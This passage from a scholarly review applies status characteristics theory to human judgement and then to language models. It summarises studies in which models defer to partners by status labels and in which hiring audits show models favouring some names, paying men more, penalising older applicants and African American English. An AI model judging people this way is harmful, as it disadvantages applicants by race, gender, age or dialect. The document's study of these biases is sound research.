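Hiding names made no difference to another 1,326 proposals, which working groups had usually commissioned and which received more attention. The organisation published 47% of these. Chairs were still much more successful than other authors, so a researcher who only compared their success rates would have reported a large effect of status, even though the names in the emails had no effect.

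Members discussed a chair's individual submission on fewer mailing lists when the email left out the chair's name. Simcoe and Waguespack conclude that a known name attracts early readers, whose comments help the authors improve the proposal.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, used a prize to separate the effect of status from that of quality. Merton had pointed out that the French Academy has only 40 seats, so Descartes, Molière and Proust never got one, and he called such people occupants of the "41st chair". Comparing winners with people who narrowly missed out should show the effect of the honour itself.

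Azoulay and colleagues studied scientists who had won appointment by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a foundation that supports leading biomedical scientists in the United States. They took papers that 424 appointees had published before their appointment, so the institute's money could not have improved the work. They matched 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had received nearly the same number of citations up to the appointment.

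Overall, the appointment raised later citations only slightly. Papers at least two years old showed no clear gain. Papers from the year before the appointment received 24 more citations over the next ten years than their matches, which averaged 68. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was concentrated among papers that covered newer topics or drew on several fields. Younger and less eminent scientists also gained more.

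These results fit Podolny's view that status matters most when quality is hard to see. But the effect appears in papers from the year before the appointment, where the matching is weakest because they have few citations to match on. Those papers may also have persuaded the committee. Azoulay and colleagues found that members of the scientific elite, from which the institute chooses its judges, did not cite the appointees' papers unusually often. The judges' own citations are therefore less likely to have caused the increase, but the judges may still have spotted better papers before other scientists did.

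### When status changes the work

Azoulay and colleagues also found that papers scientists wrote after their appointment received about 10 more citations, or 12%, than papers by similar scientists who were not appointed. When the researchers also matched papers by journal, more than a third of the difference disappeared. Appointees receive large research budgets, so some of their later papers may have been better. Ignoring this would overstate the effect of status on readers' judgements.

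Status can affect performance even when no money is at stake. Bothner, Kim and Smith (2012), in *How Does Status Affect Performance?*, describe William Foote Whyte's observation that members of a street gang bowled about as well as their standing would suggest. One low-ranking member regularly beat the leader's average when he bowled alone, but the others thought it improper for him to bowl well in front of the group.

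High status can also be a disadvantage. People who have reached the top may become complacent or spend their time on sponsors and admirers. The golfer Vijay Singh admitted to complacency and "off-course distractions" after Tiger Woods overtook him in prize money, although this may have been an excuse.

Bothner and colleagues tested the idea on professional golfers from 1998 to 2005 and on drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, from 1996 to 2003. A competitor's status rose when he finished ahead of others, especially those who had beaten strong rivals. The researchers controlled for recent results, earnings or points, age, experience and lasting differences between individuals.

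In both golf and racing, performance improved with status up to a very high level and then declined. In the simplest models, the turning point was a status score of 7.49 in golf, where the average was 0.94, and 3.23 in racing, where the average was 0.59. Few competitors were past the turning point, and the loss was small. In the model with the most controls, the highest-status golfer in the data would need only about a quarter of a stroke more per tournament than one at the turning point. The status measure is based on who beat whom, so it is closer to a record of success than to the esteem that Berger and Podolny had in mind.

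### Is it reasonable to judge by status?

The engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force could not have read all the proposals, which came to some 1,800 pages a week. If chairs usually wrote better ones, it was sensible to read theirs first, a form of statistical discrimination that favours well-known people.

Simcoe and Waguespack used a method from Gary Becker to test whether readers were right to treat a chair's name as a sign of quality. If readers had been more lenient with chairs, more of the chairs' weak proposals would have been published, and their published documents should have been less useful on average than other authors'. Other documents from the organisation cited the chairs' work more often than other authors' work, while American patents cited the two about equally. The results for academic journals were unclear, and chairs did worse in one analysis. Simcoe and Waguespack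 tentatively conclude that readers had judged the chairs' quality accurately.

Citations are an imperfect test of quality because status can affect them too, as the study of prizewinners suggests. Citations in patents are better evidence because patent authors have little reason to flatter the engineers. Averages can also mislead, since a few outstanding documents by chairs could hide many weak ones.

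Umpires' calls allow a more direct test. An umpire who cannot see a pitch perfectly might reasonably give the benefit of the doubt to someone who usually throws strikes, and this would produce the two errors in the table. About 330 of every 1,000 pitches that umpires judged were in the strike zone, so treating an average pitcher like a five-time All-Star would prevent about 6 mistakes on those pitches and cause about 14 on the other 670. The favouritism would improve accuracy only if more than 55% of a star's pitches were in the zone. Umpires may therefore be right about who is the better pitcher and still make worse calls by favouring him.

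The defence is also weaker for the academics who reviewed Smith and Inoua's paper. A name is a useful guide to what to read, but the reviewers' job was to assess the paper. An editor ordinarily knows who wrote a submission and wants to learn what the name does not reveal, so a reviewer who relies on the name repeats information the editor already has.

### Copying and feedback

Judging by status is more dangerous when other people treat the judgement as independent evidence. Suppose nine judges each have a 70% chance of correctly identifying the better of two candidates. If they decide separately, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but if eight of them copy the first, the group will be right only 70% of the time. Someone who sees nine votes for the same candidate and assumes that the judges decided separately would be more than 99.9% sure that this candidate is better.

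Copying can still make sense for each judge. A third judge who sees two colleagues choose the same candidate has good reason to trust them over a private doubt. But then the fourth judge never hears about that doubt. The same problem arises if the judges are copies of one language model, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

A similar error can build up over time. Suppose Nadia and Oscar are equally good scientists, and each year a panel gives one of them a grant. If the panels cannot see names or past results, each has a 50% chance every year. If the panels can see past results, suppose the leader's chance rises by 10 percentage points for each win they are ahead, so a one-win lead gives a 60% chance, a two-win lead gives 70%, and so on. The table shows how likely each result is after five years, regardless of who is ahead.

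| Result after five years | Panels cannot see past results | Panels can see past results |
|---|---|---|
| Five grants to none | 6% | 30% |
| Four to one | 31% | 34% |
| Three to two | 63% | 36% |

The 10 points are invented, but they are modest beside the 42-point gap between Smith and Inoua. Each panel may think it is being reasonable, since people who win more grants are usually better, but it wrongly treats the earlier decisions as independent of one another. If the panels could not see past results, a contest between equals would end five wins to none only once in 16 times, so that score would be fair evidence that the winner was better. If they can see past results, it happens three times in ten and is much weaker evidence. A sixth panel could allow for this only if it knew how much the earlier panels had relied on past results.

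By then, Nadia may also have better equipment and more assistants than Oscar, so her next proposal may actually be stronger. If researchers applied Becker's test at this stage, they would probably conclude that the panels had chosen well.

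## Whether the theory can explain a machine's judgement of people

The people on Nadia and Oscar's grant panels learned whom to respect by living among other people. A language model can also rank two scientists, but it has no such experience. If status affects its ranking, the effect must come from the text it learned from, the way its developers trained it, or the wording of the request.

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a passage of text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers in the program so that it gives a higher probability to whatever actually came next. The trained program can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. In the next stage, post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and reinforce the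 kinds of answer that human or automated judges prefer. They also use post-training to discourage prejudice, so two models that learned from similar text can respond differently to the same name.

### From text to a verdict

The argument for applying status characteristics theory to language models has four premises:

1. Text records widely shared status beliefs.
2. Training on that text reproduces the beliefs as associations.
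3. A name, title or way of speaking activates the associations.
4. The model's output then favours the higher-status person.

Text records status beliefs, but not in proportion to how many people hold them. Writers remark on what is unusual, some groups write far more than others, and opinions from 1956 appear alongside today's. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) points out that models learn from human writing full of descriptions of people, stereotypes and social norms. It also cites evidence that models flatten the diversity of human views and absorb some cultures' norms more than others'. A model could therefore learn a mixture of beliefs that no actual population holds.

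There is some evidence that training reproduces patterns of rank. In small groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other members. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models converse in paired roles such as principal and teacher. Words like "I" made up 2.3% of GPT-4.1's speech in the lower role and 1.7% in the higher role, while words like "we" made up 2.9% in the lower role and 3.7% in the higher. Two of the six models showed no such pattern.

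Post-training complicates this, because it may remove an association or only stop the model from expressing it. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for associations inside three small models. They recorded the numbers each model computed as it read statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and by beginners. They used the average difference between the two sets to measure how expert a model's internal state represented a person to be. Shifting Gemma-2-2B's internal state towards the expert end raised the share of applicants it recommended hiring from 50% to 75%, and shifting it the other way lowered the share to 25%.

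Fuentes and Mueller then changed only the user's gender, race or income. The expertise measure shifted, often without a change in the answers, which suggests that post-training can leave an association in place beneath even-handed output. But the shifts did not follow the usual status order. In Gemma-2-2B, white and Black users scored higher than Hispanic and Asian users, while in the larger Gemma-2-9B, low-income, Hispanic and Black users scored high. Fuentes and Mueller also report no significant differences by gender or race, so their strongest evidence is for income, which affected the answers too. These models associate categories with competence, but the associations do not match the beliefs that the theory requires.

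There is stronger evidence that a cue activates an association. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examined how models rated speakers of Straattaal, a variety of Dutch shared by several ethnic groups. Six of the seven models linked Straattaal to a lower social class than the other way of speaking they rated, with a gap of more than 40 points. The seventh, Qwen3-30B, showed a 10-point gap in the opposite direction.

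An active association can still have little effect on a decision. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed a model an answer from another AI agent, described as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public. Using a measure of the internal state of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, they could identify the professor 85% of the time when given one case of each description. Yet the description barely changed the model's answer.

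The last premise, that the output favours the higher-status person, has the most mixed support. Vijjini and colleagues had agents in 14 pairs of roles try to change each other's minds on topics such as health and finance. In all six models the higher-ranking agent succeeded more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. The gap was generally larger in smaller models. However, a manager has power over an employee as well as more prestige, so the gap could reflect either.

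Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, came closer to testing a diffuse characteristic. They gave one of two agents an identity, such as "woman" or "Asian", and the other none. They also prepared both agents' starting answers in advance, so only the identity varied. In debates over disputed claims, GPT-4o changed its position for a white agent in 66.4% of cases, at least 9.9 percentage points less often than for an agent of any other race. Gemini-1.5-Pro gave way to a man in 40.8% of cases, at least 3.8 percentage points less often than to an agent of any other gender. A status belief favouring white people or men should produce the opposite result.

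Li and colleagues compare this with growing public distrust of elites. Post-training is another possible cause, since Fuentes and Mueller mention earlier research in which attempts to remove bias reversed it. Li and colleagues also found that agents deferred more readily to others with the same identity, as self-categorisation theory would predict. The argument that a model's judgements follow from its training text therefore works better for job titles than for gender and race, the characteristics the theory has mostly been used to explain.

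### Which scope conditions survive

The theory covers people who want to succeed at a task and think it right to consider one another's opinions. A model has no stake in the outcome, but developers have trained it to produce answers that others judge to be good, and a user's prompt can set a goal and tell it to weigh a partner's view. The theory assumes only that people behave as if they had compared their abilities, so a researcher can apply it to a model without claiming that the model wants anything or has expectations in the human sense.

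Collective orientation matters less, because the theory extends to people who judge alone. A model that rates applicants or essays does so alone, like the recruiter reading Lakisha Washington's application.

The comparison between self and other is harder to apply to a model. A sergeant resisted an airman because the sergeant held a higher rank, but a model has no rank, schooling or salary of its own. This does not matter when the model compares two applicants, but when it works with a partner, it has a status only if the prompt gives it one, and in most uses that status disappears when the conversation ends.

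Models have something like the human tendency to keep one's own answer. Batra and colleagues relabelled another agent's answer as the model's own earlier answer, without changing a word. The odds that the model would choose it rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. This preference resembles the baseline m in the standard experiment.

The self-fulfilling cycle, in which early deference leads to more, has the least support. In the conversations that Vijjini and colleagues set up, the higher-ranking agent's advantage in persuasion did not grow. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the advantage shrank from 5.9 points after five turns to 5.1 after fifteen.

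### Reporting what most people think

When a model rates a professor above a plumber, its rating may be closer to a third-order belief, a report of what most people think, than to an expectation, because the model was trained to predict what people write. Unlike Walker and colleagues' participants, a model that learned from public text might reproduce the public ranking without having a private opinion that could differ from it.

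*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models on how willing people in different countries think others are to pay for climate action, and the models predicted these perceptions well. In the Straattaal study, telling models to answer as outsiders to the group that speaks it made no reliable difference to their ratings of social class, but telling them to answer as members of the group shrank the gap in ratings by about 12 points. So without instructions, the models rated the speakers much as outsiders would.

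Other evidence suggests that a model's report of public opinion is unreliable. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) asked models who would accept a prejudiced statement, when the right answer was that nobody could know. For statements about women, models named men 55% of the time. One version of GPT-5.1 answered "white" in 58% of its responses, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11%. If both models were reporting the same public opinion, their answers should not differ so much. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when the material was new and ambiguous, reasoning about what others believe led humans and models to stereotype in qualitatively different ways.

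Models most likely reproduce public opinion fairly well on subjects people have often written about, and improvise on others. A model's rating may therefore not be an independent second opinion. A mayor who asked a model to choose between two candidates for police chief might only get back her own guess about the town's prejudices. Researchers could check for this as Walker and colleagues did, by asking a model both for its own rating and for the rating most people would give.

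### A senior copy and a junior copy

The most direct application of the theory to machines is a Columbia University master's thesis. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapted the Air Force experiment so that two models took the place of the sergeant and his partner. Each trial had four steps:

1. Two models separately read the same film review and rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1.
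2. Each model received a description of its partner.
3. Each model saw both ratings.
4. Each model gave a final rating, after instructions that considering a partner's judgement was legitimate and that only accuracy mattered.

Barkett counted a model as deferring if its final rating moved towards its partner's by more than 0.01. In two of the six conditions, both partners were copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI. In the other four, GPT-4.1-nano worked with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. The labels described a model as a "senior expert and team leader", a "junior trainee" or an equal, and one condition had no labels.

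| Partners | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
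| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The thesis gives the number of trials per condition as 50 in the methods chapter, 497 to 499 in the results, and 500 in the discussion of limitations. The number must be about 500, because the margins of error are about four points either side, as 500 trials would produce. Fifty trials would give margins of about 14 points.

Between identical copies, the senior label lowered deference by 18 points and the junior label raised it by 15, compared with equal labels. Since the copies had the same ability, only the labels can explain the gap of 35 points. Barkett concludes that models form status hierarchies when their capability is equal.

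Barkett concludes that when models differ in capability, capability matters more than status labels. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its label, even when it was called senior. Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative ability, which a label cannot override.

The table does not support that conclusion well. If capability set the hierarchy, GPT-3.5-turbo should defer more than the stronger GPT-4.1-nano when both have equal labels, but the two rates are similar, at 77.9% and 75.7%. Both models deferred more in the mixed pairs than the identical copies did. The introductions also did not name the partner's model, so GPT-4.1-nano had little way of knowing that its partner was weaker.

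A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often than copies of the same model. Barkett calculated deference over all trials, including those in which the two initial ratings already matched, so neither model could move towards the other. Two copies of one model probably matched more often than two different models. That would make measured deference lower between copies than in mixed pairs, regardless of ability. If GPT-4.1-nano was already moving in nearly every trial where it could, this would also explain why the junior label had no effect on it in a mixed pair. The standard measure, P(s), avoids this problem because it counts only disagreements.

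The labels also differed from the sergeants' ranks because they described expertise at the task itself and indicated to the models whose judgement should carry more weight. Barkett acknowledges that this works as an instruction. In a pilot that listed only credentials, such as education and experience, the gap in deference was 6 points, which chance could easily have produced. The 35-point gap therefore shows mainly that GPT-4.1-nano follows a prompt's instructions about whose opinion counts.

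For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether models generalise from a diffuse characteristic. Barkett concludes that they do not, but no condition used a characteristic unrelated to rating reviews. Barkett also concludes that models differ from people in letting competence outweigh status, but under the theory's combining model, people also give proven ability more weight than a category. Barkett notes that the models may have learned from accounts of the Air Force experiment. Both models tested were small or old by the end of 2026, so stronger models might respond differently.

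### Rank among other agents

Batra and colleagues varied another agent's title and track record separately. They described the agent as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds that a model would choose the other agent's answer over its own earlier one.

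| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person to professor | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| Poor record to strong record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary person to professor, both with a poor record | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The record mattered more than the title in all three models, as the combining model predicts for people. The last row fits the combining model less well. In that model, a poor record does not reduce what a title adds, but here the title added nothing in Qwen and reduced influence in the other two models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description. These models seem to have counted a professor's title combined with a poor record against the agent, instead of adding up the positive and negative information separately.

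In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents, 12 of them in two family clans, which negotiated over 30 rounds about who should produce what. Like Bales's students, the agents had no assigned ranks. Some gained more authority than others, measured by how often other agents adopted their proposals. Agents that made more proposals had more authority, but talking more or having done better economically made no reliable difference.

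This resembles Bales's finding that members who made accepted suggestions went on to lead, but an agent that makes more proposals also gives others more to adopt. Ji and colleagues also wrote emotion, moral judgement and group identity into the agents' instructions, so the hierarchy does not show what models do without them.

### Predictions that would tell the explanations apart

Three competing accounts of why a model rates one person above another make different predictions. On the status account, the model combines cues much as the theory describes. On the stereotype account, it has learned that certain names and certain jobs or skills appear together. On the instruction account, it follows what the prompt states or implies about whose judgement counts.

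| Test | Status | Stereotype | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task that people associate with women | Women gain the advantage | Women gain the advantage | No effect of gender |
| An invented task that nobody associates with either sex | Men keep a modest advantage | No effect of gender | No effect of gender |
| All applicants share a category unrelated to the task | The category has no effect | The category may still shift every score | No effect |
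| Further credentials of equal value | Each adds less than the one before | No fixed pattern | Depends on the wording |
| Removing any statement about whose view counts | The effect remains | The effect remains | The effect disappears |

These predictions assume that a model has learned the traditional belief that men are more competent. Experimenters would have to establish that separately, as they should with people.

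The status and stereotype accounts both predict reversal by task type, so finding it is necessary but not sufficient to support the status account. The invented task, contrast sensitivity, can distinguish them. A model that has learned only to connect men with engineering and women with nursing should favour neither on this task, whereas the burden of proof would give men an advantage.

The theory's combining model predicts that each additional credential with no link to the task adds about 18% less to an applicant's expectation advantage than the one before it. This attenuation should hold for awards, degrees and job titles alike. A scale with a maximum score would also produce diminishing gains, so researchers should use the probabilities that the tested model gives to its possible answers and choose applicants who score well below the maximum. A sensible evaluator would also discount a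 fourth similar award, so finding attenuation would be evidence against simple adding but would not prove that status is the cause.

The clearest test would use two categories invented after the model was trained, much like the S2s and Q2s of Walker and colleagues. Researchers could tell the model that S2s usually earn more and hold more prestigious jobs, then ask it to mark identical answers to an unrelated puzzle, one attributed to an S2 and the other to a Q2. Learned stereotypes could not explain a higher mark for the S2, because the category did not exist during training. Obedience could not explain it if the prompt asked only for a mark, and a guess about average ability should not matter when the answers are the same.

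## Names and categories in automated hiring

Most tests of how language models judge job applicants use categories that people already rank. Researchers give a model the same résumé under different names and compare the answers, as in a correspondence experiment. Status characteristics theory predicts that the model will rate an applicant named Lakisha below an otherwise identical applicant named Emily if it has learned the status beliefs familiar to most Americans and nothing shows that race and gender are irrelevant to the job.

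In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how well they match a job description. The models favoured white-associated names over Black-associated ones, and favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases.

### A gap that changed direction

Two years later, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) got different results in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. Fourteen models acted as hiring managers, considering one applicant at a time and answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. The table shows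 the results for five of the models.

| Model | Released | Callback rate for white names minus rate for Black names, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | November 2024 | −0.16 (within the range of chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | −0.14 (within the range of chance) |

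GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by almost the same margin as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among real employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no reliable gap. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

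Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and later brought them closer to it. The evidence for a change between generations is weak, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. The two Llama models, released within months of each other in 2024, also differ by 2.85 points, slightly more than the 2.73 points between GPT-3.5-turbo and its successor, GPT-4o-mini.

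The one-word answers also limit the test. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. A model that rates one applicant slightly lower will still say yes to both if both are good enough, so the test detects only differences near the line between yes and no.

The reversal has three possible explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
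| Override: post-training suppresses or reverses a status belief the model learned from text | The same model penalises lower-status names before post-training but not after |
| Displacement: the belief survives in outputs that developers check less | Hiring verdicts are fair or reversed, but salaries, descriptions or reactions to a way of speaking still follow the status order |
| Artefact: the test itself creates the gap | The gap shrinks, vanishes or changes direction when the format changes and the applicants do not |

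### Before and after post-training

The override explanation is the easiest to test, because some developers publish a model both before and after post-training. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the two versions of ten such models in *Monocultural Biases*. They used data on real vacancies and careers to create pairs of applicants for 76 graduate occupations, and asked each model which applicant in a pair to call back. They then changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest someone white or Black, male or female, under 35 or over 45.

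Two models behaved as the override explanation predicts. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 chose an applicant 7.1 points less often when the name was Black, and IBM's Granite 4 chose one 6.5 points less often. Afterwards the gaps were −0.2 and +1.0 points. Without these two models, the average effect of post-training on the racial gap was close to zero. The average shift towards women was 1.1 points, and more than half of it came from one model, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3. Override therefore occurs in some of the ten models but does not explain the results in general. A weak penalty could have gone unnoticed, because models follow instructions poorly before post-training and their choices are noisier.

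Post-training also added a penalty for older applicants, lowering their chances in eight of the ten models and by 3.6 points on average. Granite 4 went from treating older and younger applicants alike to choosing the older ones 10 points less often. Bone and colleagues examined intermediate versions of only one model family. In that family, the age penalty came from the stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. That stage also improved the model's judgement of qualifications more than any other stage did. The results for age and race may differ because developers and outside critics check for racial and gender bias more often.

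Models also agreed with one another more after post-training, mostly because they had become better at identifying the stronger applicant. This agreement disadvantages weaker applicants. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as shut out when at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. The proportion of applicants shut out rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training, and among post-trained models it was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, discrimination varied widely between companies, so an applicant rejected by one employer could do better with another. That is less likely if many employers use models that make similar choices.

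### Higher salaries for men

Employers can ask a model for more than a yes-or-no callback decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short recommendation for each applicant. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous public résumés, presenting the applicant as a man and as a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, with the same qualifications and career history. Each model assessed every version both in the role of an ordinary recruiter and in the role of a senior human resources expert with fairness training.

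The male version received the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average ($756 to $2,715 a year). The role with fairness training did not reliably reduce it. When Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary on the name alone, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations.

The male and female versions differed in wording as well as name. The researchers used words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions because people often describe men and women in such terms. But a model that assigns higher pay to a "technical lead" than to a "people manager" may be responding to the work rather than the person's sex.

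To separate the effect of the applicant's name, title and pronouns from the effect of the résumé's wording, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and wrote four versions for white and Black applicants. Two were the original male and female versions. The third combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the female wording, and the fourth combined a woman's with the male wording. Comparing versions with the same wording gives the first effect, and comparing versions with the same name gives the second. The two effects add up to the whole gap. The table shows each effect as a percentage of the women's average salary, for the four models still available.

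| Model and role | Man's name, title and pronouns | Male wording | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
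| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

(* Chance could explain these differences.)

Only the first column of figures tests the status prediction cleanly, because it is the only one where the applicant's category changes while everything else stays the same. Being identifiably male reliably raised the salary in four of the eight cases, and in those it accounted for between about a third and three-fifths of the gap. The male wording raised the salary in every case, and in GPT-4o-mini it seems to explain the whole difference.

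Differences by race were less consistent. On average, Asian versions ranked highest and white and Native American versions lowest, which is not the usual American status order. When asked to identify the group, models recognised the white versions as white only 8% of the time and the Native American versions as Native American 48% of the time. In most other cases they answered that they could not tell. The low ranking of these two groups may therefore reflect how clearly a version signals a minority background rather than how the models rank the groups.

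### Why a model might call women and pay men

The two audits found opposite gender gaps, even in related models. In Gao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1's callback rate was 2.12 points higher for women than for men. In Keita and colleagues' test, a DeepSeek model acting as a recruiter set a man's salary $1,208 higher than a woman's when only the name, title and pronouns differed. Keita and colleagues think their result need not conflict with earlier findings in favour of women, since the outputs differ, but they did not test why the results differ.

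The simplest possibility is that the two questions call for different kinds of answer. A salary estimate can be a forecast of what employers pay, and women still earn less than men in comparable jobs, so an accurate forecast will be lower for the woman. This resembles a third-order belief because it describes how others treat women. A callback is a recommendation, which developers have more reason to correct. On this account, the salary gap copies an existing inequality and need not reflect a prediction that women will do worse work. An employer who used the figure to set pay would still reproduce the inequality.

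Biernat's account of shifting standards offers another explanation. People may shortlist a woman because she looks good for a woman but still value her lower in dollars, and a model that learned from them could reproduce both judgements. Researchers could distinguish the explanations by asking a model what the market would pay a candidate and what a fair employer should pay. If the model is only forecasting market pay, the gap between men and women should appear only in the first answer.

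### Penalties that names do not reveal

Models can also favour a racial group when judging hireability but rate it lower in other judgements. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, inserted names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models from nine organisations 39 yes-or-no questions about the person described. All 19 said yes to "hireable" more often for Black names than for white ones, by 3.1 points on average, and for Arab names by 7.6 points. But 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6.0 points on average.

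These results fit the stereotype account in the previous section better than the status account, although they look like displacement. A status belief should lower expectations of general competence, but 17 of the 19 models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, and 17 rated them lower on leadership. The effects were also small and often unreliable. Of 2,964 comparisons, 116 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

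The results for dialect are much stronger than those for names. Törnberg wrote short texts in Standard American English and rewrote them in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar, keeping the meaning the same and not mentioning race. The models said yes 77 points less often when asked whether the African American English versions had a professional tone, and 69 points less often when asked whether the speaker was educated. All 19 models also rated the speaker as less hireable, by 30.5 points on average, about ten times the advantage they gave to Black names.

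Employers expect standard English at work, so a lower score for professional tone could be a fair reflection of that convention. This argument is weaker for intelligence, which 16 of the 19 models also rated lower, because grammar that follows different rules is not evidence of lower ability. The sample was small, with 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of messages.

In status terms, dialect is an expressive cue, like an accent. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that models produced fairly positive stereotypes when a text named African Americans and negative ones when it only used their dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which summarises that work, the contrast was sharper in newer models trained with human feedback. Dialect matters for hiring because applicants write messages and answer interview questions as well as submitting résumés. Tan, Khoo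 and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, cite a study in which models scored transcripts of Indian interviewees below those of British ones because of how they spoke.

There are several possible reasons why post-training corrects for names and not for dialect. Törnberg points out that anyone can compare scores for Lakisha and Emily, whereas dialect bias is harder to spot. Post-training may even reinforce dialect bias. Developers often steer the training with a reward model, a program that scores answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average with texts in African American language, and often scored the standard English version higher. The dialect also makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections of training text.

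This evidence does not prove that the belief has moved from names to dialect, because the dialect penalty may be an old association that post-training did not change. Strictly, displacement would mean that the dialect penalty grows while the name penalty shrinks. A comparison like Bone and colleagues' could show this if it used dialect instead of names.

Status beliefs could also persist in résumé summaries. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million four-sentence summaries of invented résumés under names suggesting eight combinations of race and gender. The first three sentences had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how well the applicant suited the job. The facts hardly changed with the name. The fourth sentence usually changed little too, but occasionally changed a lot. For one applicant for a chief executive's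 post, a model described a capacity, "the ability to direct staff", under an Asian woman's name, and work done, "staff management", under a Black man's.

Nghiem and colleagues then had models score applicants from the summaries. When one model, Gemma, was given only the fourth sentence, changing the name moved an applicant across the pass mark in 10.2% of comparisons, against 2.9% when it was given the whole résumé. But no group consistently gained or lost. A status belief should push scores in one direction, so the theory does not explain this result. Between 72% and 88% of the unstable cases also changed a great deal when the researchers ran the same name twice, so the name mainly affected judgements that were already close to arbitrary.

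### How much the test itself contributes

The gap an audit finds between groups of applicants can depend on the wording of the prompt, so the result may reflect the audit's design more than the model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models given a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate treated Black and white applicants almost alike. When they added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in interview offers rose to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

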